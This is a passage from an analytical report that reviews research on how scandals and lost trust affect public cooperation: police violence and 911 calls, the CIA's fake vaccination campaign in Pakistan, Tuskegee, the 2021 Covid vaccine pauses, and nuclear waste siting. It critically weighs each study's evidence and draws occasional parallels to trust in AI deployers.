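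Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, showed that the main result depended on the last week in the data, 47 weeks after the story, which was far out of line with the rest. When he removed that week and reran the analysis, the story had no statistically significant effect on calls, whether about all crime or only violent crime. One week could matter so much partly because the equation has an s² term. Its curve can bend only once and is strongly affected by a point at the very end, so an odd final week can change the estimates for much earlier weeks. Zoorob also found no fall using methods that relied only on the weeks close to the story, and a plot of the raw data showed steady calls.

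Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, accepted that the week might be an outlier and dropped it. They argued that steady calls were suspicious. The story appeared in February, when crime is at its lowest, and as the weather warmed, recorded crime rose but calls didn't rise as much. Once they controlled for weekly temperature, they again found a fall in calls. They called the new results highly consistent with the old ones.

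However, the preferred curve in the revised analysis showed calls returning to expected levels within a few months, whereas the original paper had found an effect lasting over a year. The 22,200 figure comes from the original model, so it is no longer a safe estimate. The temperature control is sensible, but it was added after Zoorob's criticism, and a result that depends on such choices is weak evidence either way. Zoorob's analysis doesn't prove that nobody stopped calling, since a modest fall could go undetected in noisy data.

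Studies of other cities haven't settled the matter. Strom and Wire (2024), in *The impact of police violence on communities*, applied the same kind of analysis to a fatal police incident elsewhere and found that calls from majority-Black neighbourhoods fell. Officers also did less self-initiated work there, such as patrol checks, and slightly more in white neighbourhoods. The findings may reflect residents withdrawing from the police, officers withdrawing from those neighbourhoods, or both.

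### New York and Los Angeles after George Floyd

The murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May 2020 was a much larger shock. A bystander's video of it spread worldwide, and between 15 and 26 million Americans joined protests in the following weeks. This makes it a strong test of whether such an event can lead people to stop calling the police.

*Changes in public–police cooperation following the murder of George Floyd* (Brantingham, Mohler and MacDonald, 2022) compared calls to police in Los Angeles and New York just before and just after the murder, excluding calls that officers had started. In Los Angeles, calls about violent and property crime did not change significantly. Calls about nuisances such as noise, drunkenness and vandalism fell by about 3.7 a week in the average census tract (a district of a few thousand people), but returned to trend within two to five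 weeks. In New York, calls about property crime and nuisances rose.

The number of calls to the police depends on both how much crime there is and how much of it people report, so a rise in calls doesn't mean that New Yorkers trusted the police more that June. If crime rises by half and the share that people report falls by a fifth, calls still go up by 20%. Looting during the protests may explain some of New York's extra calls about property crime. Raw counts can therefore hide a loss of cooperation when crime rises, and a fall in crime can look like a loss of cooperation.

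### Calls per gunshot

Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2025), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, tried to avoid this problem by using a record of crime that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report it. Many American cities have microphones on buildings that detect and locate gunfire. For 13 cities, the researchers divided the number of 911 calls to the police by the number of shots detected in the same neighbourhoods, and called the result the call-to-shot ratio. Their 2020 data included 12.1 million calls and 55,523 shots.

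After Floyd's murder, the ratio of calls to detected shots fell by over 50% and stayed low until the end of the year. Detected shots more than doubled in the following weeks, while calls fell by nearly 25%. The drop in the ratio was about as large in majority-white neighbourhoods as in majority-Black and majority-Hispanic ones. This fits national polling, in which favourable opinions of the police fell in all four racial groups tracked.

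The drop in the ratio of calls to shots depends heavily on the rise in gunfire. If calls fall by 25% while shots double, the ratio falls by 62.5%. If calls don't change and shots double, it still falls by 50%. The number of calls fell by only about half as much as the ratio, so a reader who sees "over 50%" may wrongly think that half of all callers gave up on the police.

A rise in gunfire can also lower the ratio when everyone is as willing to report as before, because hardly any of the calls are about gunfire. Let S be the number of shots, p the average number of calls about each shot, and O the number of calls about everything else, from burglary to noise. The ratio is then:

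(pS + O) / S = p + O/S

Ang and colleagues' data had about 150 calls to the police for every detected shot, and only about one of those calls was identifiably about gunfire. At that rate, a district with 100 shots would have 15,000 calls, 100 of them about the shots. If the shots doubled and people reported each one as before, calls would rise only to 15,100. The ratio would fall from 150 to about 75 calls per shot, although nobody had become less willing to call the police.

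Other crime must therefore rise in proportion to gunfire for the ratio to measure willingness to report. The researchers use gunshots as a proxy for crime in general, which may be reasonable in an ordinary year. But in the summer of 2020 gunfire rose far faster than usual, and the data contain no evidence that burglaries and noise disturbances doubled as well.

Ang and colleagues ran the comparison in several other ways, and the estimated fall varied widely. The percentages below give each estimate as a share of the average ratio.

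| What Ang and colleagues compared | Fall after Floyd's murder |
|---|---|
| All calls per person killed or injured by gunfire | about 75% |
| All calls per detected shot | about 62% |
| Calls started by civilians, per detected shot | about 57% |
| All calls per detected shot or automatic alarm | about 31% |
| Calls about shots fired, per detected shot | 22% |

The row on people killed or injured shows that gun violence really did rise, so the microphones weren't just picking up fireworks, which were common that summer. But the arithmetical problem remains, because this row also divides all calls by something that rose steeply. Adding burglar and other automatic alarms brings in crimes besides shootings, and the fall shrinks to 31%, much nearer to the fall in calls itself.

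The last row comes closest to measuring how the public responded to hearing a gun, because it compares calls about gunfire with the amount of gunfire. Its 22% is probably the best estimate of lost reporting that the gunshot data can give, but it has weaknesses. The researchers had to pick out these calls from descriptions that differ between cities and are often poorly kept. Calls about shots fired also rose for four weeks during the protests before falling. Dale Lehman noticed the same rise when commenting on an earlier draft, and wondered whether the ratio was a good measure of cooperation at all. His comments appear in *Police violence reduces civilian cooperation and engagement with law enforcement*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Brantingham and colleagues also cite research showing that people call about a smaller share of shots where gunfire is most frequent, perhaps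 because they get used to it. A sudden doubling of gunfire might therefore lower the share of shots reported even if people trusted the police as much as ever.

### The pandemic, the protests and police activity

Floyd was murdered 73 days after the United States declared a national emergency over Covid-19. Ang and colleagues compared those 73 days with the 73 days after the murder, so both periods fall within the pandemic. They adjusted for the time people spent at home, using Google's location data, and for calls and gunfire on the same dates in 2019. The fall stayed above 50% each time. They then repeated the analysis as if the murder had happened on each of 1,000 randomly chosen earlier dates, and only 3.1% of those dates produced a fall as large.

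These checks make it unlikely that the usual summer rise in crime or a slow pandemic trend produced the result. They can't separate the effect of the murder from that of other changes in the same weeks, such as businesses reopening or the surge in shootings. The effect of the protests is also hard to separate, because they were part of how news of the murder spread. But the ratio had still not recovered by December, and the researchers date the end of the protests to early July.

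Another possibility is that the police pulled back first and people saw no point in calling. But response times hardly changed in the three cities where Ang and colleagues could measure them, and Mikdash and Zaiour (2023) found no sign that police activity fell near the sites of earlier police shootings in Minneapolis. Strom and Wire's findings support this explanation, so it may hold in some cities.

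Ang and colleagues also argue that the ratio tracks trust by comparing cities before the pandemic. Cities where more people viewed the police unfavourably had fewer calls per shot, while calls per resident showed no such pattern. But this comparison covers only 11 cities, and cities with a lot of gunfire may have both fewer calls per shot and a lower opinion of their police. Within each city over time, the link was real but small. When unfavourable opinion rose by one standard deviation, the ratio fell by a tenth of a standard deviation.

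### What victims say about not reporting

The most direct evidence on motive comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which interviews about 160,000 American households a year and asks victims whether they told the police and, if not, why. Ang and colleagues examined 8,287 crimes from 2020. On average, 12.8% of crimes went unreported mainly because victims mistrusted the police, and that share rose by 1.6 percentage points after May. The share that went unreported because victims considered the matter private or minor did not change significantly, as one would expect if mistrust was the cause.

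This evidence avoids the problem of counting gunshots, because it starts from crimes that people say they suffered. It implies that about 16 more of every 1,000 crimes went unreported because of mistrust, with a margin of error from almost none to about 32. The mistrust category includes victims who thought the police would harass them as well as those who thought officers would be slow or wouldn't care. Someone who expects a slow response may still believe that the police hold their power rightfully, so part of the rise may reflect doubts about competence rather than lost legitimacy.

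The effect among victims may be small because people keep calling the police when they have no alternative. Desmond and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which 35% of Black respondents expected the police to take a burglary complaint seriously, compared with 60% of white respondents, yet about nine in ten of each group said they would report the burglary. In Los Angeles, too, only calls about nuisances fell, and people can more easily put up with a loud party than with a robbery. Witnesses probably have more freedom to stay silent than victims do, and call records don't show when a witness decides not to give a name, so the greatest loss of cooperation may be one that researchers can't see.

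The evidence supports a link between lost legitimacy and lost cooperation after an extreme and widely seen abuse of power, but the link is much smaller than the headline figures suggest, and weaker still for less famous events. Mikdash and Zaiour studied dozens of less publicized police killings in Minneapolis between 2009 and 2019. Compared with the surrounding areas, detected gunfire rose by 3–6% on the blocks where the killings happened and calls about it stayed the same, which implies that people reported only a slightly smaller share of shots. A wrongful facial recognition match or a mistaken benefits decision is a milder event than a killing, and a deployer could lose some goodwill and some tips from witnesses without any visible change in the number of calls. Steady call figures therefore wouldn't show that the deployer had kept the public's consent.

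## What happened to vaccination when confidence fell?

Vaccination is better documented than calls to the police, where researchers rarely know what happened to the people who didn't call. Health workers record each dose on a child's card, and governments count cases of the diseases that vaccines prevent. Economists have used these records to trace how a loss of trust after a scandal affected parents' decisions about vaccination and, in turn, polio cases among children.

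### The CIA's sham vaccination drive

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with that of his sister, who had died in Boston. A Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, ran a vaccination campaign as cover and hired health workers who didn't know its purpose. In March 2011 they began giving hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor neighbourhood, and a few weeks later they moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. American special forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July the *Guardian* reported the ruse.

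Islamist groups in Pakistan had falsely claimed for years that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. Now the Pakistani Taliban could point to a real doctor who had used vaccines for spying. A religious edict they issued in June 2012 cited Afridi as proof that polio workers could be spies.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, used a household survey covering 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012 to estimate how the revelation and the propaganda affected vaccination. Parents who vaccinate against polio mostly do so in a baby's first three months. Parents of children born in late 2010 had therefore usually decided before the news broke, while parents of children born after July 2011 decided after it.

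People in some districts were also likely to be more receptive to the Taliban's message than people in others. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used the vote share of a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election as a proxy for sympathy. If the news and propaganda discouraged parents from vaccinating, vaccination rates should have fallen more between the older and younger children in districts where the coalition had done well.

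The data fit that prediction. After the revelation, vaccination rates at each age dropped in districts with high Islamist support and stayed much the same in districts with little. The table gives the extra fall for each additional standard deviation (the typical distance of a district from the average) of Islamist support.

| First dose of vaccine | Average share vaccinated | Extra fall per standard deviation | Fall as a share of the average |
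|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 points | about 14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | 5.4 points | about 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 points | about 19% |

The working paper's abstract gives this result as a fall of 12 to 20%, while the abstract of the journal version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), gives 23 to 39%. Both ranges describe the same effect. The journal version's figures are larger because they compare districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles of Islamist support, which are nearly two standard deviations apart, roughly double the distance used for the smaller figures. The working paper contains both sets of figures.

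A Cato Institute brief on the same research gives a third figure, a fall of 9 to 13% per standard deviation. The 12 to 20% figure is also per standard deviation, so the estimate itself must have changed between versions. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

These figures do not measure the share of Pakistani children who missed a vaccine because of the CIA. They compare districts with one another, so they would not reflect a loss of confidence that was equal everywhere. The fall in the most sympathetic districts also cannot be applied to the whole country, since the coalition won only 3% of the national vote in 2008.

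Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose on a vaccination card. This explains the low averages in the table, because only 3.6% of parents said they had not vaccinated their child against polio. Two findings suggest that real vaccinations fell, and not just that distrustful parents stopped keeping the card. Card ownership changed no differently in districts with more Islamist support, and each standard deviation of support was associated with 0.83 more polio cases per district per year, against an average of 0.89. Those counts are small and cover only 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014, but only about one infected child in 200 shows visible symptoms, so a single case can mean that the virus has spread widely.

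Vaccination seems to have fallen because parents refused vaccines, not because health workers failed to offer them. The number of vaccination drives changed similarly across districts, and most attacks on vaccinators happened after the children in the study were born or in areas it did not cover. Rates for polio and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus fell by about three points more among girls than among boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccines were meant to sterilise girls. Parents in these districts also became less likely to consult a formally trained doctor when their children fell ill.

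Vaccination fell most where people got their news from religious leaders, relatives or traditional gatherings instead of newspapers and television. The mainstream press covered the ruse thoroughly, so the scandal probably reduced vaccination mainly through a group that was already campaigning against vaccines. That limits how far the result applies to an AI scandal, which may have no such group ready to exploit it. The drop was smaller among children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators began to enlist religious leaders and carry religious books and videos that endorsed vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that this outreach may explain the recovery, but they did not test this.

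The CIA's use of a vaccination programme as cover in Pakistan is an extreme example of a deployer bearing almost none of the loss it causes. Pakistani children caught polio, and Pakistani health workers came under suspicion for something they had not done. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American public health schools protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again. The pledge ruled out the practice altogether, rather than leaving future officials to weigh the intelligence they might gain against the vaccinations they might lose.

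### Tuskegee and the mortality of Black men

The Tuskegee syphilis study, a better-known scandal in American medicine, has led to a larger and more disputed claim. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis, to observe the course of the disease. Its doctors withheld penicillin long after it became the standard treatment and discouraged the men from seeking care elsewhere. An Associated Press reporter exposed the study in 1972.

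In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) asked whether the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study had kept other Black men away from doctors. They compared Black men aged 45 to 74 with white men and Black women of the same ages, before and after the exposure. They then tested whether the differences grew with closeness to Tuskegee, assuming that men who lived nearer would identify more with the victims. For each standard deviation of closeness, Black men made 1.29 fewer routine visits to a doctor a year relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women. Their mortality rose by about 3.5% relative to white men and about 7% relative to Black women.

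Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure of the Tuskegee syphilis study cut Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years. In 1980 white men of that age could expect to live another 29.55 years and Black men another 25.61, so 1.4 years is about 35% of the gap. No other study of lost trust has reported such a large loss in years of life.

This long chain of reasoning has several weak points. The Incidental Economist's *Trust in doctors, care seeking, and men's health*, a commentary published soon after the working paper, noted that the survey asked about trust in doctors only in 1998, so nobody knows how much these men trusted doctors before 1972. Something else may also have changed in the south-eastern United States around then. The commentary described it as odd that the effect appeared only in men, since Black women knew about Tuskegee too.

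Alsan and Wanamaker had tried to address some of these problems. They repeated the analysis with other places substituted for Tuskegee, and the estimates for Tuskegee were larger than 92% to 98% of the others. They argued that men would identify more than women with the male victims and had less experience of doctors. Controlling for unemployment, imprisonment and health spending made little difference.

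In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, the economist Robert Kaestner (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the earlier paper relied on unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty methods, and gave no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study had raised Black men's mortality. He accepted that such a study could plausibly have made Black people mistrust doctors, so the dispute is mainly about whether the mistrust led to deaths.

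The 1.4-year estimate should not be used to calculate the cost of lost trust until that dispute is resolved. Pakistan provides better evidence, partly because the effect is easier to link to lost trust. Babies are vaccinated within months of their parents' decision, whereas a man who avoided doctors in 1973 might die of heart disease in 1980 for many reasons.

### When regulators paused a vaccine

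Drug regulators in 2021 had a harder choice than the institutions in the two scandals, which had behaved indefensibly. By 10 March that year, doctors had reported 30 cases of blood clots among about five million people in Europe who had received the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19. That was six cases per million, no more than expected in the general population, and nobody had yet established that the vaccine caused them. Many European countries stopped using it anyway. The European Medicines Agency declared it safe on 18 March, as *Information and vaccine hesitancy* records, and most of the countries resumed within days. In April American officials recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of clots, and lifted the pause ten days later.

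A regulator could estimate one side of this choice with simple arithmetic:

extra deaths ≈ doses delayed × risk of dying of Covid-19 during the delay × share of that risk the vaccine removes

Suppose a country gives 100,000 doses a day, pauses for a week and gives the missed doses the following week. If an unvaccinated person's chance of dying of Covid-19 in that week is 1 in 20,000, and the vaccine removes 80% of the risk, the pause leads to 700,000 × 1/20,000 × 0.8 = 28 deaths. These inputs are invented, but a health ministry would have had its own. It had no such formula for how many people might refuse every vaccine because the regulator had paused one, or because the regulator had seemed to ignore a danger. Critics and regulators both appealed to public confidence. Critics said a pause would destroy it, while regulators said they were acting out of caution.

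*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared uptake in 19 countries that paused the vaccine with uptake in nine that didn't, up to early May 2021. In the countries that paused, the share of adults with a first dose of any Covid-19 vaccine was about half a percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been, and the share with two doses about 1.5 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Jain and Lorgelly concluded that regulators should be wary of abandoning their normal safety procedures just to protect public confidence.

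The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. The reported p-value for first doses, 0.86, implies a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so the pause could have lowered uptake by several points without the study detecting it. People in countries that did not pause also heard that neighbouring countries had. If the news put them off, the comparison would understate the damage.

People's stated intentions changed more in surveys. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used weekly data on more than 35,000 people in the European Union, about a quarter of whom said they were unlikely to be vaccinated. That share rose by four percentage points in the week after the suspensions, but most of the rise was short-lived. People with high trust in science barely reacted, while hesitancy rose by over eight points more among people with low trust,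 mainly because they feared the vaccine. This fits the evidence on nuclear power and genetically modified food, where prior attitudes shaped how people responded to bad news.

Carrieri and colleagues had no comparison group that hadn't heard the news. Their estimate of four points therefore combines the effect of the pause with that of the clot reports, which people would have heard anyway. A regulator needs to know whether the public reacts better or worse to a clot report with a pause than to the same report without one, and by how much. Neither study can show this.

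The American evidence is divided. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* reported that nearly everyone had heard of the pause but that hesitancy did not rise. Some people who had been hesitant in early April had received a dose by the end of the month. Vaccination did slow at about that time, which the project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributed to a shortage of willing people who were still unvaccinated. *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, an analysis of weekly vaccination figures, instead attributed a significant decrease to the pause. That result depends on an estimate of how fast vaccination would have gone without the pause, at a time when willing people were running out, so a small error in the estimate could create or hide an effect.

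The damage to the paused vaccine is much clearer. In a SurveyMonkey poll from the week before the Johnson & Johnson pause, 46% of women aged 18 to 48 who were willing to be vaccinated said they would take that vaccine. A week later 17% said so, although willingness to be vaccinated at all held mostly steady. *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, a PLOS Blogs post that reviewed 12 studies of the two pauses, likewise found that confidence in the suspended vaccines fell, with little sign that safety fears spread to the others.

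This differs from the experiments on algorithms, in which people who read about one failure expected other algorithms to fail too. People knew vaccines by name, such as AstraZeneca and Pfizer, and could tell which one to avoid, whereas a claimant seldom knows which company built the software that decides her case. Europeans and Americans could also choose another vaccine. In Italy, according to research that Carrieri and colleagues cite, the suspension shifted people towards the Pfizer vaccine.

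South Africa had no such fallback. It had decided against using AstraZeneca because of doubts about how well it worked against the local variant, and was giving Johnson & Johnson to front-line health workers. When it followed the American pause, its programme stopped for two weeks just as a large wave of infections was about to begin. The harm from the same precaution can therefore vary greatly between countries, depending on what people can use in the meantime.

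The pauses might have helped even if they also did harm, because a regulator that stops a product at the first sign of danger might earn trust that helps it later. The PLOS writer thought regulators being less cautious than their public was a greater long-term threat, but she found too little research on trust in regulators to draw a conclusion. Jain and Lorgelly's data end after 15 weeks and Carrieri and colleagues' data end in April 2021, so neither study can show how the pauses affected confidence in later vaccines.

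### Candour against acceptance

Officials who pause a vaccine also have to decide how frankly to describe its drawbacks. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes preregistered experiments by the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. When people learned of a vaccine's negative features, they became less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more.

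Acceptance and trust moved in opposite directions, so an official who measured only one would misjudge the policy. An official judged on this month's vaccinations would play down the side effects, while one responsible for the next ten years of vaccination campaigns might accept fewer doses now in return for more trust later. Discounting would make that gain in trust look smaller because it comes after the loss in vaccinations, whereas in the usual AI deployment the loss comes later.

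Petersen and colleagues measured trust straight after people had read the information, so the later benefit is an inference. Stedtnitz et al. also measured confidence after bad news, in an experiment on 2,165 people in December 2020. Some participants read about a hypothetical vaccine with a range around its safety and effectiveness, while others saw a single figure. Those shown the range were no less inclined to take the vaccine or to believe the statistics. When all participants then learned that the results were worse than expected, though still within the range, confidence held up better among those who had seen the range.

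The two results are compatible, because admitting that a figure is uncertain is milder than telling people about side effects. An AI deployer could similarly publish its expected error rate as a range before launch. A police force that had forecast between one and ten false alerts in its trial could report the eighth without embarrassment, whereas the eighth would look like a broken promise if the force had promised almost none. The experiment suggests that publishing a range would reduce support only slightly at the start, though it concerned a vaccine that was not yet available, and no participant had suffered from an error.

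### Where the parallel with AI fails

People can usually refuse a vaccine. A Pakistani mother could turn away the vaccinators at her door, and a German could wait for a different product, so researchers can measure confidence by counting who accepts. A passer-by in Croydon can avoid having a camera scan her face only by staying away from the street, and a benefits claimant has a similarly limited choice. The number of faces scanned or claims processed might therefore stay the same after a scandal that would have halved demand for a vaccine.

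The percentages from Pakistan therefore can't be applied to a benefits system or a police camera. Even if parents and claimants lost the same amount of trust, they would respond differently. Some claimants would give up, but others would apply anyway and complain, go to court or vote for a party that promised to scrap the system, and no single count covers all of these responses.

Choice also limits the harm when a deployer gets things wrong. Someone who believed the AstraZeneca vaccine was dangerous could take another one without coming into conflict with the health service. People who can't avoid a system can only object to the institution that uses it. Their objections may damage the institution's legitimacy more than they reduce use of the product, and the loss could be larger for that reason, though the vaccine studies can't be used to test this.

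The parallel holds better for AI systems that people can opt out of. The patients who opted out of sharing their doctors' records behaved much as the Pakistani parents did, and the health service could count them. A hospital that lets patients refuse an AI reading of their scans would get a similar measure, and a sudden rise in refusals would be an early warning. Even there the measure is imperfect, because a patient may consent out of trust in the hospital or to avoid annoying her doctor.

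Harm is also easier to see in vaccination than in algorithmic decisions. Doctors reported the clots, so regulators knew of 30 cases among five million people within weeks, and a child paralysed by polio will be seen by a doctor. A woman whom an algorithm wrongly turns down for a benefit may assume that she didn't qualify and not report the error, so the agency has no case to count.

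## What did the search for nuclear waste sites show about winning consent?

A community has to accept or refuse a nuclear waste site together, unlike a vaccine, which a parent can refuse alone. Reactors produce spent fuel that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and most specialists want to bury it in a repository, a set of tunnels deep in stable rock. Everyone who uses the electricity benefits, while one district takes the waste. Some governments have imposed a site, and others have asked for volunteers. The United States tried to impose one and failed, and its public accounts show how much that has cost.

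### Yucca Mountain and the fuel nobody collected

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for burying spent nuclear fuel and charged utilities a fee for it. The Department of Energy signed contracts to start collecting the fuel by 31 January 1998. In December 1987, while the department was considering sites in Texas, Washington state and Nevada, Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevadans, whose state had no power reactors and had already hosted the country's nuclear weapons tests, called the 1987 law the "Screw Nevada bill".

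Nevada officials sued and refused water for the drilling at Yucca Mountain. In 2002 the governor vetoed the site, as the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 allowed, and Congress overrode him. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, while Harry Reid of Nevada was Senate majority leader. Congress then stopped funding the project. By then the government had spent about $15 billion on its search for a repository, most of it at Yucca Mountain.

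Nevadans doubted the Department of Energy as well as the safety of the Yucca Mountain site. For *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990), Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 people in the state and 1,201 across the country. Nevadans' willingness to accept the repository depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the department to run the site safely.

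The utilities meanwhile had to store the fuel at their own plants, and they sued for the cost. According to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), the government had paid them $12.2 billion by 30 September 2025, $8.9 billion of it in settlements and the rest in court judgments. The department expects to pay another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion. Sixteen cases are still pending, and past claimants keep filing new claims. *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that Connecticut Yankee, whose only reactor closed in 1996, recently asked for a sixth round of damages.

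Nevada's refusal didn't cause all of this. By 1989 the department had postponed the opening to 2010, so it would have missed the 1998 deadline even with a willing host. Just before the halt, Cawley (2009) told a House budget hearing that the department expected to owe utilities more than $12 billion if it began to accept fuel by 2020. Its estimate of the total is now $50.8 billion to $56.5 billion. The increase of roughly $40 billion gives a better idea of what the halt itself cost, though it also includes the effects of inflation and of longer reactor lives, which leave more fuel to store. The estimate could rise, because the department assumes that Congress will change the law to allow a temporary central store.

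Even so, this is a rare case in which refused consent has led to payments that anyone can look up. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for claims against the government, so the department's own share of the loss (the *s* of the earlier formula) is close to zero. Morgan Lewis' *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories* (2024) put the total paid a year earlier at about $11.1 billion, so damages rose by about $1.1 billion in a year. For 2025 Congress gave the department $55 million for the programme that plans how to store and move the fuel.

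### Places that could say no

Sweden began much as the United States did. From the late 1970s its waste company, SKB, drilled test holes at places it had picked for their rock, and protesters stopped the work at several of them. In 1992 SKB wrote to every municipality to ask for volunteers. Storuman and Malå, in the north, allowed feasibility studies but voted against going further, in 1995 and 1997 respectively, and SKB left both. It later studied two municipalities that already had reactors, and chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, in 2009.

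A 1987 Finnish law lets a municipality veto any nuclear facility. The waste company Posiva studied four places in detail and settled on Olkiluoto, in Eurajoki, which already had reactors. Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in favour in 2000. Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to come forward in 2010, and 22 did, knowing they could withdraw. In November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation both agreed.

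| Country | Who could refuse | Search began | Site settled | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | The municipality | 1983 | 2001 | Operating licence application in 2021, trial run without real fuel from 2024 |
| Sweden | The municipality, though the government can override it in special cases | 1992 | 2009 | Government approval in 2022, construction from January 2025 |
| Canada | Each volunteer community | 2010 | 2024 | Regulatory review, with opening planned for the 2040s |
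| United States | The state, though Congress can override it | 1983 | 1987 | Halted in 2010 |

*In Whose Backyard?* (Di Nucci and Brunnengräber, 2017) notes that the countries closest to having a repository have preferred voluntary processes. These processes are slow. Finland took 18 years to settle on a site and Canada took 14, whereas Congress took about five. But a refusal during a voluntary search does little damage, because it comes early and the company can try other places. When Storuman refused, SKB lost only the work on a feasibility study. Nevada refused after Congress had dropped every alternative, so when the project stopped, the whole programme stopped too.

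### The Swiss payment survey

To economists, the obvious way to treat a community that bears a burden for everyone else is to pay it. In spring 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in central Switzerland, where the waste company Nagra wanted to build a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. They published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), and Frey and Jegen repeated the figures in *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2000).

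The researchers asked 305 residents of the region whether they would accept the repository in their community. With no mention of money, 50.8% said yes, 44.9% said no and 4.3% didn't care where it went. They then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. The amount was 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs per person per year, depending on the respondent. Support fell to 24.6%.

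The sums were large for households with a median income of 5,250 francs a month. If children counted as residents, the top offer would have given a family of four nearly half a year's income every year. The size of the offer made no significant difference to the answers. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) records a smaller fall, from 41.0% to 27.4%, in the paper's second sample of 206 people, which retellings usually leave out.

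Frey calls the mechanism crowding-out. People do some things from a sense of duty, and a payment can weaken that sense. In simplified form, a resident accepts the repository if

D + m − R > 0

where D is the value she places on doing her civic duty, m is the payment and R is the burden of living near the waste. Suppose D is 10 and R is 8. She accepts without payment, because the total is 2. Now suppose an offer of 5 makes the matter feel like a sale, and D drops to zero. The total becomes 5 − 8 = −3 and she refuses. A payment backfires whenever it is smaller than the duty it destroys.

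The model also implies that a large enough payment would win people back, since an offer of 9 would bring the total to 1. But tripling the offer made no visible difference. Perhaps even the largest sum did not make up for the burden, or the samples were too small to show the gain. With 86 to 117 people at each price, a difference of up to about 12 percentage points between the lowest and highest offers could easily have gone unnoticed.

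A payment may also work as a warning. Somebody who hears that parliament will pay her 7,500 francs a year may reasonably conclude that the site is worse than she had thought, so R rises while D stays the same. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) describes a large randomised experiment in Germany in which payments to the community made no difference to acceptance of a new power line and payments to individuals lowered it. This could mean either crowding-out or a danger signal. According to Schnedler and Vanberg (2014), a review of economic experiments on crowding-out found that only about a third of them fitted an explanation based on information, and that much of the effect came from how the offer framed the situation. But many of those experiments involved simple tasks with no hidden danger, so the warning explanation is much more plausible for nuclear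 waste.

The most useful check on the survey is how people voted. *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* (Krütli and colleagues, 2010) describes the case of the proposed site, Mount Wellenberg, in the canton of Nidwalden. The host village, Wolfenschiessen, stood to receive compensation. In 1995, 55.3% of its voters backed the project on a turnout of 89.5%, and in 2002, 55.6% backed a revised version. Based on the survey, one would have expected about a quarter to do so. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey offered money to individuals while the real scheme gave it to municipalities, and a vote after years of campaigning differs from an interview. Still, the survey's famous collapse in support didn't happen in either vote.

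The project failed anyway, because the canton as a whole voted against it, with 52% against in 1995 and 57.5% in 2002. The neighbouring village of Dallenwil was among the strongest opponents. It would have had the construction traffic next door, but Nagra had at first promised it no money and hardly consulted it. The payments were extended to Dallenwil before the second vote, but 62.9% of its voters still said no.

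The Swiss result is best read as a warning that payment can lower acceptance, since other studies found mixed effects. In Pennsylvania, where a developer hoped that townships would volunteer to take radioactive waste, researchers asked 509 township supervisors how they would vote if the cash offer tripled. Frey and Jegen report that tripling the offer lowered support by 11 percentage points, but only after the analysis allowed for the extra public support that the supervisors expected the money to bring. In Boston, payment raised support for ordinary private housing nearby but not for affordable housing, according to *How self-interest and symbolic politics shape the effectiveness of compensation*. A 1980 survey in rural Wisconsin, reported in *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities*, suggested that incentives could win support for a nuclear waste site.

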